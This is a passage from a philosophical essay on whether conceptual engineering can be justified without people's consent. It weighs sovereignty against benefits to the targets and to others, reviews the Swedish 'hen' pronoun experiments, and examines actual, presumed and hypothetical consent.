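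This makes it harder to justify changing people's concepts only to tidy up their thinking. An engineer would have very little reason to remove a false association that never affected anything a person cared about, let alone to override the person. Not everyone starts from Crisp's position, and Smyth, another philosopher, argues against judging concepts by their consequences.

Crisp mentions autonomy among the things philosophers have counted as part of well-being. If sovereignty matters only as part of well-being, losing some of it is a loss to weigh against the 210 units, and the benefit of a good enough concept can always outweigh it. Crisp also notes that people need knowledge to make autonomous decisions, so engineering can promote autonomy. An engineer might even claim that the targets would end up with more autonomy than before.

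That claim could be true without answering the complaint, because people may become better at making decisions through something nobody had a right to do to them, just as a country may be better run after an invasion. Sovereignty in Feinberg's sense is about who gets to decide, and becoming better at deciding doesn't settle that. Crisp leaves room for this concern by allowing that respect for persons or their dignity may give reasons less directly tied to well-being. But Crisp doesn't say how strong these reasons are, so we can't use a theory of this kind to determine whether 210 units are enough.

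### Mistakes about what is good for people

Mill's main worry about paternalism was that the paternalist may be wrong. People who silence an opinion can't be certain that it is false, and Mill thought that they assume their own infallibility if they claim to be. People can usually express a thought in other words when a word is removed, so removing a word isn't quite the same as silencing an opinion. But an engineer who removes a word to stop an inference is relying on the inference being bad.

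Experts can disagree about whether a concept is defective even after careful research. Landes (2025), in *Conceptual Engineering Should be Empirical*, notes that Machery and collaborators used experiments to conclude that the concept of innateness is defective. But Khalidi (2009), in *Should we eliminate the innate*, disputes the case for eliminating it. One defence of the concept is that the properties associated with innateness tend to occur together in the study of cognition, even if they don't in other sciences. If that is right, editors who deleted "innate" everywhere would deprive cognitive scientists of a fairly reliable inference.

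Robert Mark Simpson, writing about education, raises a different difficulty. The aims of an inquiry change as it goes on, and someone who doesn't consult the inquirer isn't well placed to keep track of them. Simpson thinks that benefiting people as thinkers depends on helping them learn things relevant to their interests. A philosophy student might start out wanting to know what guides people's behaviour, but become more interested in what they sincerely accept on reflection. Schwitzgebel's use of "belief" would have served the student's original interest, but it now draws attention away from what the student wants to study. Kitsik thinks the problem is pressing for projects that redirect attention, and it would remain even if the engineer had made no factual mistakes.

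Experiments might provide a partial answer. Andow (2020), in *Fully experimental conceptual engineering*, argues that researchers can use experiments to find out both what people's concepts are like now and what people want them to do. On this proposal, the standards for a good concept either depend on some population's commitments and desires or are at least reliably reflected in them. Andow argues that there would be no point in trying to meet the standards if nobody's considered views gave any clue to what they were.

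An engineer who did this research would know more about the targets' good than one who guessed. But a survey describes a group at one time, and Simpson argues that individuals' aims change. The population that sets the standards may also not be the targets. To keep up with the targets' aims, the engineer would have to consult them repeatedly, and might as well then ask whether they want the change.

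Engineers can also be wrong about what an intervention will do, even when they are right about what people need. Teresa Marques warns that well-intentioned engineers can cause "meaning perversions", like the shifts in "heroic" and "enemy of the people" under oppressive regimes. Crisp asks how likely it is that a liberal campaign to change concepts of race and gender would provoke an illiberal campaign to turn the same words into slurs. Open persuasion can have unintended effects too, but people who know what improvement the engineer promised are better able to notice that it hasn't happened and go back to the old concept.

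### When the engineer is certainly right

These doubts all lower either the chance of success or the size of the benefit, so an engineer with good enough evidence could answer them. If the benefit were certain, the extra benefit of pressure in the invented example would rise to 350 units. Feinberg would still object, because he ranked autonomy above a person's own good.

This seems too strong as an absolute rule about concepts. Suppose people in a town think "inflammable" means that something won't burn, and a safety board quietly gets manufacturers to print "flammable" instead. A resident who later found out might feel managed, but would struggle to argue that the board should have relied on leaflets. The benefit is large and nearly certain, and the residents already want it. This is much harder to say of a project that aims to make people think more accurately or pay attention to different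 things.

Who receives the extra benefit also matters. In the invented example, pressure would change at least 350 people whom persuasion would not. Some of them may never have heard the argument, and the engineer could try harder to reach them. Others may not mind being steered, but the engineer can't tell which ones. The rest heard the argument and turned it down. They have already exercised the right that Feinberg defends, and an engineer who overrides them for their own good relies on a judgment about their good that they have considered and rejected.

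## Benefit to other people and the evidence that it follows

People who have heard and rejected an engineer's argument can say that the quality of their thinking is their own business, but that reply is much weaker if their thinking harms somebody else. Feinberg ranked a person's autonomy above that person's own well-being, which leaves open how autonomy compares with the well-being of others. Conceptual engineering is often meant to benefit other people. Activists who want people to drop a slur, for example, mostly act for the sake of those it insults, and they care about the speakers' false inferences because of what the speakers then do.

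Such a project is still paternalistic by Kitsik's definition, because it aims to improve the speakers' thinking as a means to something else. But its defenders no longer have to claim that they know what is good for the speakers, only that the speakers' thinking harms other people. The speakers can dispute this, but if it is true, they can't reply that they are willing to accept the harm, since it falls on someone else.

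### Jurors and defendants

In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman used the jury as a central example of epistemic paternalism. But few people would defend withholding evidence of a defendant's past crimes from jurors mainly for the jurors' sake. A wrong verdict leaves jurors with a false belief, but it may also send an innocent defendant to prison. Ahlstrom-Vij relied on this difference in a 2018 passage that Kitsik quotes. He argued that any legitimate claim the jurors have against interference is "trumped by considerations about the welfare of others", such as the defendant and the people the defendant allegedly wronged.

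It is safer to accept that the jurors have a complaint and ask whether the defendant's interests outweigh it than to deny that they have any claim. The argument for denying it is that sovereignty covers only a person's own affairs, and a verdict is also the defendant's affair. But most beliefs affect other people sooner or later, so this argument would leave hardly anyone with a claim over their own mind.

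The defendant's interests also make gentler methods less attractive, such as letting jurors hear everything and teaching them about their bias. Jurors could reasonably accept a few more mistakes in return for more control if only their own accuracy were at stake, but they can't accept those mistakes on the defendant's behalf.

Withholding evidence from a jury is easier to justify than most conceptual engineering, though. A judge keeps particular evidence from the jurors for one trial, under public rules, and the jurors are about to exercise power over someone else. An engineer who changes a common word may affect how people think about a whole subject for years, and most of those people aren't exercising that kind of power.

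### Why Clifford's argument proves too much

Conceptual engineers who want to avoid specifying who is harmed might appeal to W. K. Clifford's 1877 argument that even an apparently trivial false belief can have far-reaching consequences. As Kitsik summarises it, people revise their other beliefs to fit the false one and interpret new evidence in its light. They may then act on the resulting beliefs or pass them on. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous might come to distrust doctors, mistake ordinary fevers for side effects, and persuade a neighbour not to vaccinate a child.

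Clifford concluded that we owe it to other people to govern our beliefs well. It doesn't follow that other people may step in when we govern our beliefs badly, although a defender of conceptual engineering could use that inference to justify intervening even where nobody can point to a particular harm. I may owe it to my children to look after my health, but that doesn't entitle a neighbour to replace the food in my fridge.

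Kitsik tests the argument with a case from Emma Bullock, in which someone secretly plays lectures on quantum mechanics to a sleeping person. Suppose this is an effective way to teach the subject. The sleeper's ignorance might one day harm someone in a way nobody can foresee, and another person who understands physics will probably do society some good. If such considerations were enough, they would justify these lectures, and others on tax law and first aid. Kitsik thinks they can't justify even the first lecture, which seems right.

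Clifford's argument applies to conceptual engineers too. If false beliefs spread and do damage, a mistaken engineer who can change how a whole population thinks is more dangerous than a mistaken private citizen. The risk that errors will spread is therefore also a reason to be careful about letting anyone change everybody's concepts at once.

### What an appeal to other people needs

Suppose the sleeper starts work tomorrow operating a hospital's radiotherapy machine. Now there is a definite harm to prevent, because patients could receive the wrong dose. But if the machine calculates the dose and a physicist checks it, the sleeper's ignorance of quantum mechanics makes no difference. Even if it did, the lectures might not help, since a half-taught operator could gain confidence without becoming more competent. And if lectures would help, someone could wake the sleeper and offer a course.

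An engineer who appeals to the good of third parties therefore needs four things:

1. an identified harm to other people
2. evidence that the targets' present concept contributes to the harm
3. evidence that the proposed change, made by the proposed means, would reduce the harm
4. no gentler route to the same result

The jury case meets these requirements fairly well. The harm is a wrong verdict, people tend to give a defendant's past crimes too much weight, and jurors can't overrate evidence they never hear. Teaching jurors about the bias is gentler than withholding the evidence but might not work as well.

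The second requirement is harder to meet for concepts than it looks. People who use a slur may be more hostile to its targets than people who don't, but they might use the slur because they are already hostile. The third requirement can fail even if the second is met, because changing how people talk may leave their old associations in place, as Fischer's early evidence about "homophobic" suggests. How the engineer makes the change also matters, because a word that people adopt after hearing a good argument might affect them differently from one they adopt to avoid a scolding.

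Under the fourth requirement, as with benefits to the targets themselves, only the benefit that open persuasion wouldn't achieve counts in favour of overriding anyone. Some alternatives don't change people's concepts at all. A law against discrimination in hiring is more coercive than a campaign about words, but it restricts what employers do, and they can obey it without anyone having changed how they think.

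The benefit doesn't have to be certain. A publisher that stops printing a slur in its own books exercises little control over anyone, so it needs only modest evidence that the change will make somebody safer or better off. People who try to get others fired for using a word should have much better evidence of such a benefit.

### The Swedish experiments on "hen"

In *Language influences mass opinion toward gender and LGBT equality*, Tavits and Pérez (2019) tested whether a pronoun can make people more favourable to women and to lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Swedish has a masculine pronoun, *han*, and a feminine one, *hon*. A linguist proposed the gender-neutral *hen* in 1966, but it remained obscure until a children's book used it in 2012 and set off a public debate. The Swedish Academy included it in its 2015 glossary. By then nearly all Swedes knew the word, and many viewed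 it favourably.

A polling firm recruited Swedish adults for three online experiments. In the first two, with 315 and 1,840 participants, everyone saw a drawing of an androgynous figure walking a dog. Participants in the first experiment rated the figure 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (clearly male) to 5 (clearly female). The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of the three pronouns to use in a three-sentence description of what the figure was doing.

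Participants then continued a story about meeting someone who was interested in running for political office, and gave that person a first name. Finally, they named politicians, which showed how readily women came to mind, and said whether more women or more men should hold various posts. They also rated their feelings towards gay and transgender people and gave their views on matters such as same-sex marriage and gay members of parliament.

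| | First study (315 people) | Second study (1,840 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of *hen* on giving a non-male name, compared with *han* | 0.361 | 0.249 |
| Effect of *hon* on giving a non-male name, compared with *han* | 0.465 | 0.587 |
| Link between non-male names and warmer feelings towards gay and transgender people | 0.268 | 0.292 |
| Link between non-male names and acceptance of gay people in society and politics | 0.352 | 0.273 |
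| Link between non-male names and preferring women for political posts | 0.019 | 0.027 |

All these results were statistically significant. The first two rows measure shifts in people's underlying tendency to choose a non-male name. For *hen* in the larger study, the shift amounts to at most about 10 percentage points in the share of people who chose one. The next two rows give the change in opinion, in standard deviations, associated with each unit of that tendency. The last row gives the change as a fraction of the whole scale, so 0.027 is 2.7 percentage points.

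Multiplying the effects at the two steps gives a rough estimate of how much *hen* might have changed opinions through the names. For feelings towards gay and transgender people in the larger study, 0.249 × 0.292 is about 0.07 of a standard deviation. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. The change is small, but it could still matter across millions of people.

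Random assignment gives good reason to think that the pronoun affected which names people chose. It doesn't support the link from names to opinions in the same way, because nobody assigned the names. People who already favour women in politics may find it easier to imagine a woman running for office, and they will also give more favourable answers later, whatever pronoun they used. Tavits and Pérez accordingly describe the names as "associated with" the opinions. Comparing the opinions of people who wrote *hen* with those of people who wrote *han* would avoid the problem, but the paper's main results don't include this comparison.

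Participants might also have guessed which opinions the researchers would like and adjusted their answers. Tavits and Pérez reasoned that adjusting answers takes longer, but the second survey took about twelve and a half minutes, with no significant difference between pronouns. In a third experiment, 1,238 people listed the first names they thought of on hearing one of the pronouns, and half of them had only 15 seconds. The time limit did not significantly change the pronoun's effect. These checks make it less likely that people were choosing names to please anyone. They are weaker evidence about opinions, because the third experiment didn't ask for any and the time taken for a whole survey is a crude measure of how carefully someone answered a few of its questions.

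The third experiment did find a clear effect on whom people think of. Of the names people gave for *hen*, 32% were unisex, compared with 1% for *han* and 0.5% for *hon*. But this partly just shows that Swedes know what *hen* means.

The results for *hon* make it harder to defend a new word with these experiments. In the larger study, writing *hon*, the ordinary Swedish word for "she", increased non-male names by more than twice as much as writing *hen*. If the aim is to get people to think of women as possible politicians, talking about women more often may do at least as well. The case for *hen* is stronger if the aim is to include people who are neither men nor women, since *han* and *hon* are both wrong for them.

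### What a survey can tell us about lasting benefit

Participants gave their opinions in the same short survey in which they had used the pronoun, so we can't tell how the effect would change over time. It might fade within the hour, build up because people who adopt a pronoun use it many times a day, or disappear as they get used to it.

The experiments also don't measure what Swedes gained when *hen* entered the language. Nearly everyone in every group already knew the word, so the results concern the effect of having just written it. And Sweden made a great deal of progress towards equality between 1966 and 2012, while hardly anyone used *hen*.

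A change in opinion also may not reduce the harm. A transgender person benefits when an employer treats them fairly or a neighbour leaves them in peace, and people who report slightly warmer feelings in a survey may not behave any differently. The experiments provide some evidence that the masculine pronoun contributes to a bias, and weaker evidence that another pronoun would reduce it. To show a lasting benefit to anyone, an engineer would need to follow people for longer and look at what they do. Researchers could, for instance, persuade randomly chosen schools or employers to adopt a new usage a few years before the others, then compare how people fare in the two groups. Comparing places that chose to adopt a word with places that didn't would be misleading, because more egalitarian places are probably quicker to adopt it.

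An earlier study by the same researchers suggests that how an engineer introduces a change could matter. In *Language Influences Public Attitudes toward Gender Equality*, Pérez and Tavits (2019) studied 1,200 people who spoke both Estonian, which has no grammatical gender, and Russian, which does. People interviewed in Estonian gave more egalitarian answers. The article also offers some evidence that language has less effect when people have social norms about acceptable behaviour in mind. Engineers who rely on social pressure bring such norms to mind, so they can't assume that their project will have the same effect as a survey without that pressure.

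Introducing *hen* didn't require strong evidence of benefit, because the word joined *han* and *hon* without replacing them, after years of public argument, and people could go on talking as before. A project that punished people for saying *han* would require much stronger evidence.

### The case against ameliorative analysis

In their draft essay *Plain Language Politics*, Flanigan and Davis (2022) oppose what they call ameliorative analysis, the attempt to change the shared meaning of existing concepts for moral or political ends. They describe it as "counterproductive, inegalitarian, and disrespectful". Evidence could show that it is not counterproductive, but could not refute the charge of disrespect, which is a moral complaint. The charge that it is inegalitarian is partly moral and partly empirical.

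Flanigan and Davis argue that changes in language usually follow social change, so conceptual engineers get credit for something that was happening anyway. They consider the suggestion that married women could gain legal protection against rape by their husbands only once people's concept of rape included it. They reply that reformers ended coverture, the doctrine that prevented married women from owning property, without redefining property or marriage. The reformers drew attention to the harm it did and appealed to men's own interests. Flanigan and Davis infer that reformers could have dealt with marital rape in the same way, if necessary by defining a new category of wrong that husbands could commit.

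The history of English law gives some reason to doubt the comparison. Parliament gave wives control of their own property in 1882, but the courts didn't accept that a husband could be guilty of raping his wife until 1991. Many things could explain the delay, but the first reform clearly didn't bring about the second. Inventing a category for what husbands do would itself be conceptual engineering in the wider sense, which includes introducing new concepts. Flanigan and Davis oppose changing the meaning of a word that people already use, so their objection bears less directly on new words such as *hen*, although they could still say that *hen* was a result of Swedish equality and not a cause.

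Other critics share some of these doubts. *What's wrong with conceptual amelioration* (2026) argues that ameliorators tend to overstate how much conceptual change matters for social change, though it allows a role for amelioration in criticising ideology. *Politics, words and concepts* argues, more radically, that once we have a concept we couldn't get rid of it without "something like brain surgery". That paper takes having a concept to mean being able to represent a category, and we could keep that ability while weakening the associations that a word calls up. Someone who stops using a slur still knows what it meant, but may think of the stereotype less often.

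Flanigan and Davis also predict a backlash. They draw on research about American politics to argue that moralised language deepens partisan divisions and that people reject ideas they associate with the other side. People also resist a definition that would make them blameworthy for something they hadn't thought was wrong. If someone widens the meaning of "racism", for example, those who used the narrower meaning may feel accused. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* adds that people often have incentives to obstruct conceptual engineers, which is a less emotional reason to expect resistance.

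This prediction is plausible, but the evidence for it is as indirect as the evidence that *hen* helps anyone. Most of the research Flanigan and Davis cite concerns how partisans respond to issues and messages in general, and they infer from it what would happen if somebody tried to change a concept. In Sweden, support for *hen* grew during the debate, but Tavits and Pérez note that the issue was never intensely ideological there and that the Swedish right includes a feminist movement. So the Swedish case doesn't refute a prediction about polarised politics, but it suggests that backlash depends on where and how a change is proposed.

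A conceptual change that people adopt can still hurt those it was meant to help. Some reformers want people to think of disability as a mere difference between bodies rather than a bad one. Flanigan and Davis point out that this could reduce political support for disability benefits, since people may see less reason to pay benefits for a mere difference. A conceptual engineer who checked only whether attitudes towards disabled people had become more respectful would miss that loss.

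Engineers can also mistake compliance for success. In an invented example, James, who went to college, corrects Betty, who didn't, when she says "illegal immigrant". Betty doesn't want an argument, so she stops using the phrase around him. James may think he has changed her mind, but her views are the same as before, and he has lost a chance to learn what they are. If enough people behave like Betty, an engineer can't tell from how often people use a word whether anyone's thinking has improved, let alone whether immigrants are better off.

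Flanigan and Davis also use Betty in their argument about equality. Egalitarians object when some groups have more opportunity than others to influence politics. In Flanigan and Davis's view, elites drive conceptual engineering, and people without an elite education are blamed and excluded when they miss a change in usage. Pinder and Nimtz's advice to begin with influential speakers supports this. Flanigan and Davis also cite research in which only white Americans with college degrees responded to coded racial messages, and suggest that elites may have concepts that others lack. But they acknowledge that this explanation is speculative, and that more recent work found the response only among racially resentful white liberals.

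Even if elites lead most projects, some of theirs could reduce inequality, for example by giving badly treated workers a name for what is happening to them. An engineer who appeals to other people's welfare should still count the Bettys among those people. A project that makes one disadvantaged group slightly safer but exposes another to ridicule has a smaller net benefit than its supporters may think.

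As an alternative, Flanigan and Davis recommend plain language politics, in which speakers replace a contested word with terms that both sides understand in the same way, and then state their moral judgment outright. Instead of saying "healthcare is a human right", for example, someone could say that the government should set up a single-payer healthcare system. Flanigan and Davis admit that this also has risks, because ordinary terms may reflect existing injustices. An engineer should still consider this gentler route, particularly if the aim is a change in policy. It is less promising if the harm comes from associations that a word calls up automatically, or if people have no shared term for what is wrong.

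Flanigan and Davis's complaint about disrespect would remain even if a project had every benefit its supporters hoped for. They think that ameliorators treat people who disagree with them about how to use a word as if those people had misunderstood it. They call this gaslighting, because it makes competent speakers doubt their competence. This complaint differs from the one about sovereignty, since someone can insult my understanding without gaining any control over it. It fits Sterken's example well, in which Sarah answers Ben as though he had said something he didn't mean. But it doesn't fit an engineer who says openly that a word now means one thing and ought to mean another, because people can refuse that proposal without being told that they don't know their own language.

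## Actual, presumed and hypothetical consent

A project's benefits can at most outweigh its targets' complaint. Consent would remove the complaint, since paternalism, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* defines it, requires acting without the person's consent. Hodges (2020), in *Consent and Concepts*, describes consenting as something we do by speaking, like promising, and suggests that people who consent give up their right to object.

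Conceptual engineers who can't get everyone's consent may claim something close to it. They may say that people agreed indirectly, would rather not be asked, will be grateful later, or would agree if they knew more.

### Agreement from every speaker

Five biologists who share a laboratory can agree over lunch to stop saying "innate". Each of them knows what the change is for and can refuse, so nobody has a complaint. Requiring everyone's consent can't work for a whole language, because a single contrarian could block almost any change. Suppose that each of 1,000 speakers has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, and that they decide independently. The chance that all of them accept it is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

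Giving everyone a veto would also protect the existing concepts, which people didn't consent to either. Queloz and Bieber point out that pupils first learn to use concepts uncritically and only later learn to reflect on them. This lack of consent to existing concepts is a good reason not to require unanimous consent before changing a shared one, but it doesn't show that people who refuse have no complaint. Changing the concept despite their refusal needs some other justification, such as the authority to change something shared, which Smyth treats as a separate condition.

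If 900 of the speakers accept the proposal, they can change how they talk. The other 100 will then hear the word in its new sense every day, and their own associations may gradually shift. The 900 haven't wronged them just by talking as they like, because they aren't trying to shape anyone else's thinking. But an engineer who recruited the 900 in order to influence the other 100 is trying to change how people think after they said no.

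Even when people say yes, the alternatives they were offered matter. Hodges argues that we always consent to one option as opposed to certain others, just as someone can prefer Thai food to pizza without preferring it to everything. Suppose a charity asks its staff to choose between two new definitions of "poverty" and doesn't let them keep the present one. The staff have consented to one new definition over the other, but not to giving up the definition they had.

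It also matters why people consent. David Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024) begins with the standard case of someone who agrees to hand over money to avoid being beaten up. His consent isn't valid. Engineers who enforce new ways of talking with the harsher penalties that Thomasson lists, such as ostracism, can get agreement in a similar way. An employee who accepts a new vocabulary to avoid dismissal has hardly consented to a change in how she thinks. Milder pressure, such as a friend thinking less of me for using a slur, is different because she is entitled to her opinion and I can decide how much it matters to me.

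### Agreement through experts and professions

People often defer to experts on the exact meaning of a word. A patient who worries that she has arthritis is worried about whatever doctors call arthritis, even if she couldn't define it. Social externalists hold that a word's meaning depends on how the experts in a community use it. A conceptual engineer might therefore say that speakers who defer to experts have agreed in advance to the experts' revisions.

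Bartoli (2025), in *Social externalism and the implementation challenge*, argues that conceptual engineers face serious obstacles if they rely on experts to revise socially and politically significant words. Bartoli uses Derek Ball's distinction between two views of whose usage determines a word's meaning. "Power Metasemantics" takes account of how inequality distributes credibility and authority. On this view, marginalised groups can change a word's meaning, but only with great difficulty. "Virtue Metasemantics" ties meaning to people who deserve to be followed, whether or not they have power. Bartoli thinks this view also has problems, which may support Cappelen's doubts about whether anyone can control meaning. One obvious problem is that people who disagree about what racism is will probably also disagree about who understands it best.

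Bartoli asks whether experts can change meanings, but the answer also affects consent. If powerful people determine what "racism" means regardless of what others think, other speakers haven't agreed to anything by using the language. If speakers can't tell whom to follow, they haven't chosen anyone to decide for them. Even the patient who defers to doctors about "arthritis" has only let them decide which diseases count as arthritis. She hasn't asked them to manage what comes to mind when she hears the word, which is what conceptual engineers want to change on the psychological view.

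Members of a profession come closer to consenting. Queloz and Bieber cite the World Health Organization's regular revisions of its classification of diseases as an example of coordinated conceptual change. Doctors need to mean the same thing by a diagnosis, and lawyers and insurers need to know what doctors mean. Because people who train as doctors can find out that the definitions will change, benefit from the coordination, and can leave, they have consented to the procedure for revising definitions, even if not to each revision.

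Consent to a procedure covers only the people who gave it. When the World Health Organization added "gaming disorder" to its classification, doctors had arguably accepted the procedure, but teenagers and their parents, who may now think differently about gaming, had not. Consent also covers only the procedure people accepted. Authors who submit papers to a biology journal expect the editors to correct their grammar and question their claims, but they haven't agreed to let the editors secretly delete the word "innate" to change how biologists think.

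### People who would rather not be asked

It takes time to consider an engineer's reasons, and some people would rather spend that time on other things. They may prefer to go along with conceptual changes, and be glad that well-meaning engineers are making sure the changes are good. Kitsik accepts that this attitude is reasonable, but doesn't think engineers can assume that all their targets share it.

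Kitsik compares changing someone's concepts without asking to hugging someone without asking. Perhaps most people enjoy an unannounced hug and would be annoyed if you asked first. Others, who are also reasonable, regard it as a violation of their bodily sovereignty. If you don't know which kind of person you are facing, it seems better to ask or keep your distance.

The argument relies on an asymmetry between two mistakes. You violate someone's right to refuse if you hug them when they object, but if you don't hug someone who would have liked it, you disappoint them and probably don't violate their sovereignty. Kitsik understands sovereignty as mainly a right not to be treated in certain ways without our consent, not a right to be treated in the ways we prefer. If 900 out of 1,000 targets would rather not be consulted, the other 100 might still have a complaint if they aren't asked, while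 asking everyone would only annoy the 900 and take some of their time.

Kitsik leaves open how far the comparison holds. In some ways engineers are in a harder position than huggers. You can ask someone about a hug in a few seconds and hug only the people who say yes, but it is difficult to consult a whole population, and an engineer can't easily change a common word only for those who agree. On the other hand, a hug is brief, and people notice it and can step back, whereas they may never notice that a word has acquired new associations. The difficulty of asking counts in the engineer's favour, but it doesn't show that anyone consented.

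Sometimes it is safe to presume consent. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) mentions Tom Dougherty's example of gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. Nearly everyone would want this, and the touch is trivial. The safety board that quietly replaced "inflammable" with "flammable" could presume consent on similar grounds, since hardly anyone wants to misread a fire warning. An engineer can't presume consent in this way when changing a word whose meaning people argue over.

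People may mind not being asked even if an engineer can predict that they would say yes. Enoch describes Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, people may like a proposed concept but dislike someone slipping it into their thinking. An engineer who believes that people don't want to be consulted could ask them once, in general terms, whether they do. Anyone who says they would rather leave such matters to others has given actual consent, within whatever limits they set.

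### Thanks that come later

Parents restrict their children in ways the children resent at the time. Gerald Dworkin (1972), in *Paternalism*, describes this as a wager that the child will eventually recognise that the restrictions were wise. For Dworkin, the consent that matters is "future-oriented consent", which depends on what the child will come to welcome. *The Duty Against Paternalism* defends the related view that interference requires consent, but the consent may come afterwards.

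An engineer who relies on later consent begins the project without it. If the targets never consent, the engineer has changed their minds without permission and may be unable to undo the change. Gratitude also isn't consent. I might be glad a friend read my diary, because she discovered I was ill and found me a doctor, but still think she had no right to read it.

The parents' wager is acceptable with children because they can't yet make fully rational decisions, but Gerald Dworkin doesn't simply extend it to adults. Some philosophers have argued that adults are often irrational too, so someone who interferes with them is only doing what they would do if they were rational and isn't really opposing their will. Dworkin rejects this argument as a way of hiding the fact that we are interfering.

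Dworkin prefers to start from cases of actual consent. Odysseus ordered his men to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him, because he knew the Sirens' song would change his mind. A biologist who has trouble giving up the word "innate" could similarly ask her colleagues to correct her every time she says it, even if she protests. Her consent would permit them to correct only her.

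Most people have made no such arrangement. But we all know that we can be ignorant and irrational, and Dworkin suggests it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" against this by letting our representatives restrict us in certain ways. We decide which restrictions are acceptable by asking what fully rational people would agree to. Dworkin thinks they would agree to some measures that protect goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want. They might also accept a waiting period before decisions that are dangerous and hard to reverse.

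Much conceptual engineering is difficult to justify in this way. Dworkin's clearest cases include the smoker who wants to stop but lacks the willpower, since we impose nothing on him that he rejects. The biologist who asked for help is like this smoker, but her colleagues may be happy with their concept. Dworkin warns that when people disagree about what matters, an argument about what rational people would accept may be a disguised argument about values. This is a particular danger for projects that redirect attention, because an engineer who says that any rational person would want to think more about some topic may just be saying that the topic is important. Associations also change slowly, so people who wanted insurance against decisions that are hard to reverse might want some protection from conceptual engineers.

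### What people would have agreed to

An appeal to what rational people would accept relies on hypothetical consent, which nobody has actually given. The best-known objection to relying on it comes from Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they were temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and convictions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker version of an actual one.

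Suppose we are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. You want to abandon the hand, but I refuse because I am about to win. You might say that I would have agreed to abandon it if we had discussed the possibility before the game. On Ronald Dworkin's view, this is only a vivid way of saying that your solution is fair. If I can show that it isn't, my imaginary agreement gives you no further argument.

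In Dworkin's other example, I don't know on Monday that my painting is valuable, and I would sell it to you for $100 if you asked. On Tuesday I find out what it is worth. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle you to make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday. My hypothetical agreement depends on ignorance, whereas engineers usually appeal to what people would accept if they knew more, so the poker game is the better comparison. If informed people would accept a new concept because it leads to fewer false inferences, the engineer can just point to the false inferences.

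Dworkin allows that hypothetical consent can matter when a doctor finds someone unconscious and bleeding. If the patient would have agreed to a transfusion, he has lost nothing by not being asked. But Dworkin's reason is that the patient was already inclined to agree at the time. A conceptual engineer who says that people would agree if they were better informed isn't describing their present inclinations, which the engineer could find out by asking them.

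Enoch's defence of hypothetical consent takes the poker objection seriously. Applied to conceptual engineering, it goes like this:

1. A change is permissible because its targets would agree to it under certain conditions.
2. They would agree because of certain underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
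4. So the change is permissible because of the underlying reasons.
5. So the hypothetical agreement does no work in justifying the change.

Enoch accepts the argument's first four steps but denies that the fifth follows. Several physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have had the same biological effect, the substance's solubility is a more informative explanation of the effect than its particular structure. Similarly, an unconscious patient might have agreed to a transfusion out of fear of death, love of her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor may only need to know that she would have agreed. Enoch thinks this reply works better if we ask what she would say if she were conscious than if she were rational, because asking what she would say if she were rational is already close to asking what she has reason to do. So the reply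 gives less help to conceptual engineers who say that people would agree if they were thinking rationally.

### Why hypothetical consent can't answer a complaint about sovereignty

Enoch also has a test for when hypothetical consent can replace actual consent. We should ask why we wanted actual consent, and whether hypothetical consent would serve the same purpose. By analogy, imaginary water can't replace actual water for someone who is thirsty, because it wouldn't quench their thirst.

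Enoch finds one purpose by comparing two unconscious patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse a transfusion because of her faith. The other would refuse because he is afraid of needles. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat the frightened man. He is unsure about the believer, but is confident that treating her is more problematic. Their answers if awake wouldn't explain the difference, since both would refuse. Their later feelings don't explain it either, because the believer might be perfectly happy afterwards to have been saved.

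According to Enoch, her refusal expresses a commitment she identifies with. She wants to have it and to act on it, while the frightened man may wish he could get rid of his fear. Treating her against her faith attacks who she is. The concern here, which Enoch calls non-alienation, is that people should be able to live by their own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve this concern, because asking what people would accept under the right conditions can reveal their commitments and filter out desires they don't identify with.

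But actual consent can also matter because of sovereignty. Enoch imagines that he asks his daughter for the salt at dinner and she refuses to pass it because she is worried about his health. Her refusal doesn't alienate him from his deep commitments, since salt isn't among them. Still, if he insists, the decision is his, and she can't justify refusing by saying that he would decide differently under other conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent, as a response to sovereignty, "really is no consent at all".

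The objection to conceptual engineering is about sovereignty. If Enoch is right, an engineer can't answer it by showing that the people targeted would have agreed, even if it's certain that they would have.

A defender of conceptual engineering could reply that Enoch asked for the salt, whereas most targets of engineering have never refused anything. But they haven't refused because nobody gave them the chance. Enoch does say that sovereignty no longer seems relevant in the same way once a patient is unconscious, but these people are awake and able to decide. Suppose the daughter had secretly filled the salt cellar with a substitute before dinner. Her father would never have asked for the real thing, but she would still have taken the decision away from him. Enoch's political example supports this, since a ruler who governs in perfect accordance with everyone's deep commitments is still a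 dictator if the people have no say.

Enoch allows that we may be respecting a composer's sovereignty when we correct a note she has apparently written by mistake. Once she insists that the note is right, though, we can't claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it. A conceptual engineer might compare correcting the note to correcting someone who writes "flout" when they mean "flaunt". But most conceptual engineers want to replace concepts that people are using as they intend to, not to correct slips of this kind.

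Hypothetical consent can still make a project less objectionable. An employer committed to treating people fairly might automatically assume that a secretary is a woman, and this association may be as alien to him as the other man's fear of needles. Another person might have built her life around her religion's teaching that marriage is a sacrament. If an engineer changes both people's concepts without asking, both can complain that this violates their sovereignty, but only the religious woman can add that the engineer has made her thinking conflict with something she lives by.

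### When the change produces the approval

Appealing to people's approval of a change in their own concepts raises a special problem, because people use concepts to judge whether a change was good. An engineer may therefore have altered the standards by which people later approve of the change. A patient's gratitude for a transfusion isn't produced by the new blood, but a new concept may itself produce people's gratitude for it. Predictions about what people would say have the same problem if we imagine them as already using the new concept.

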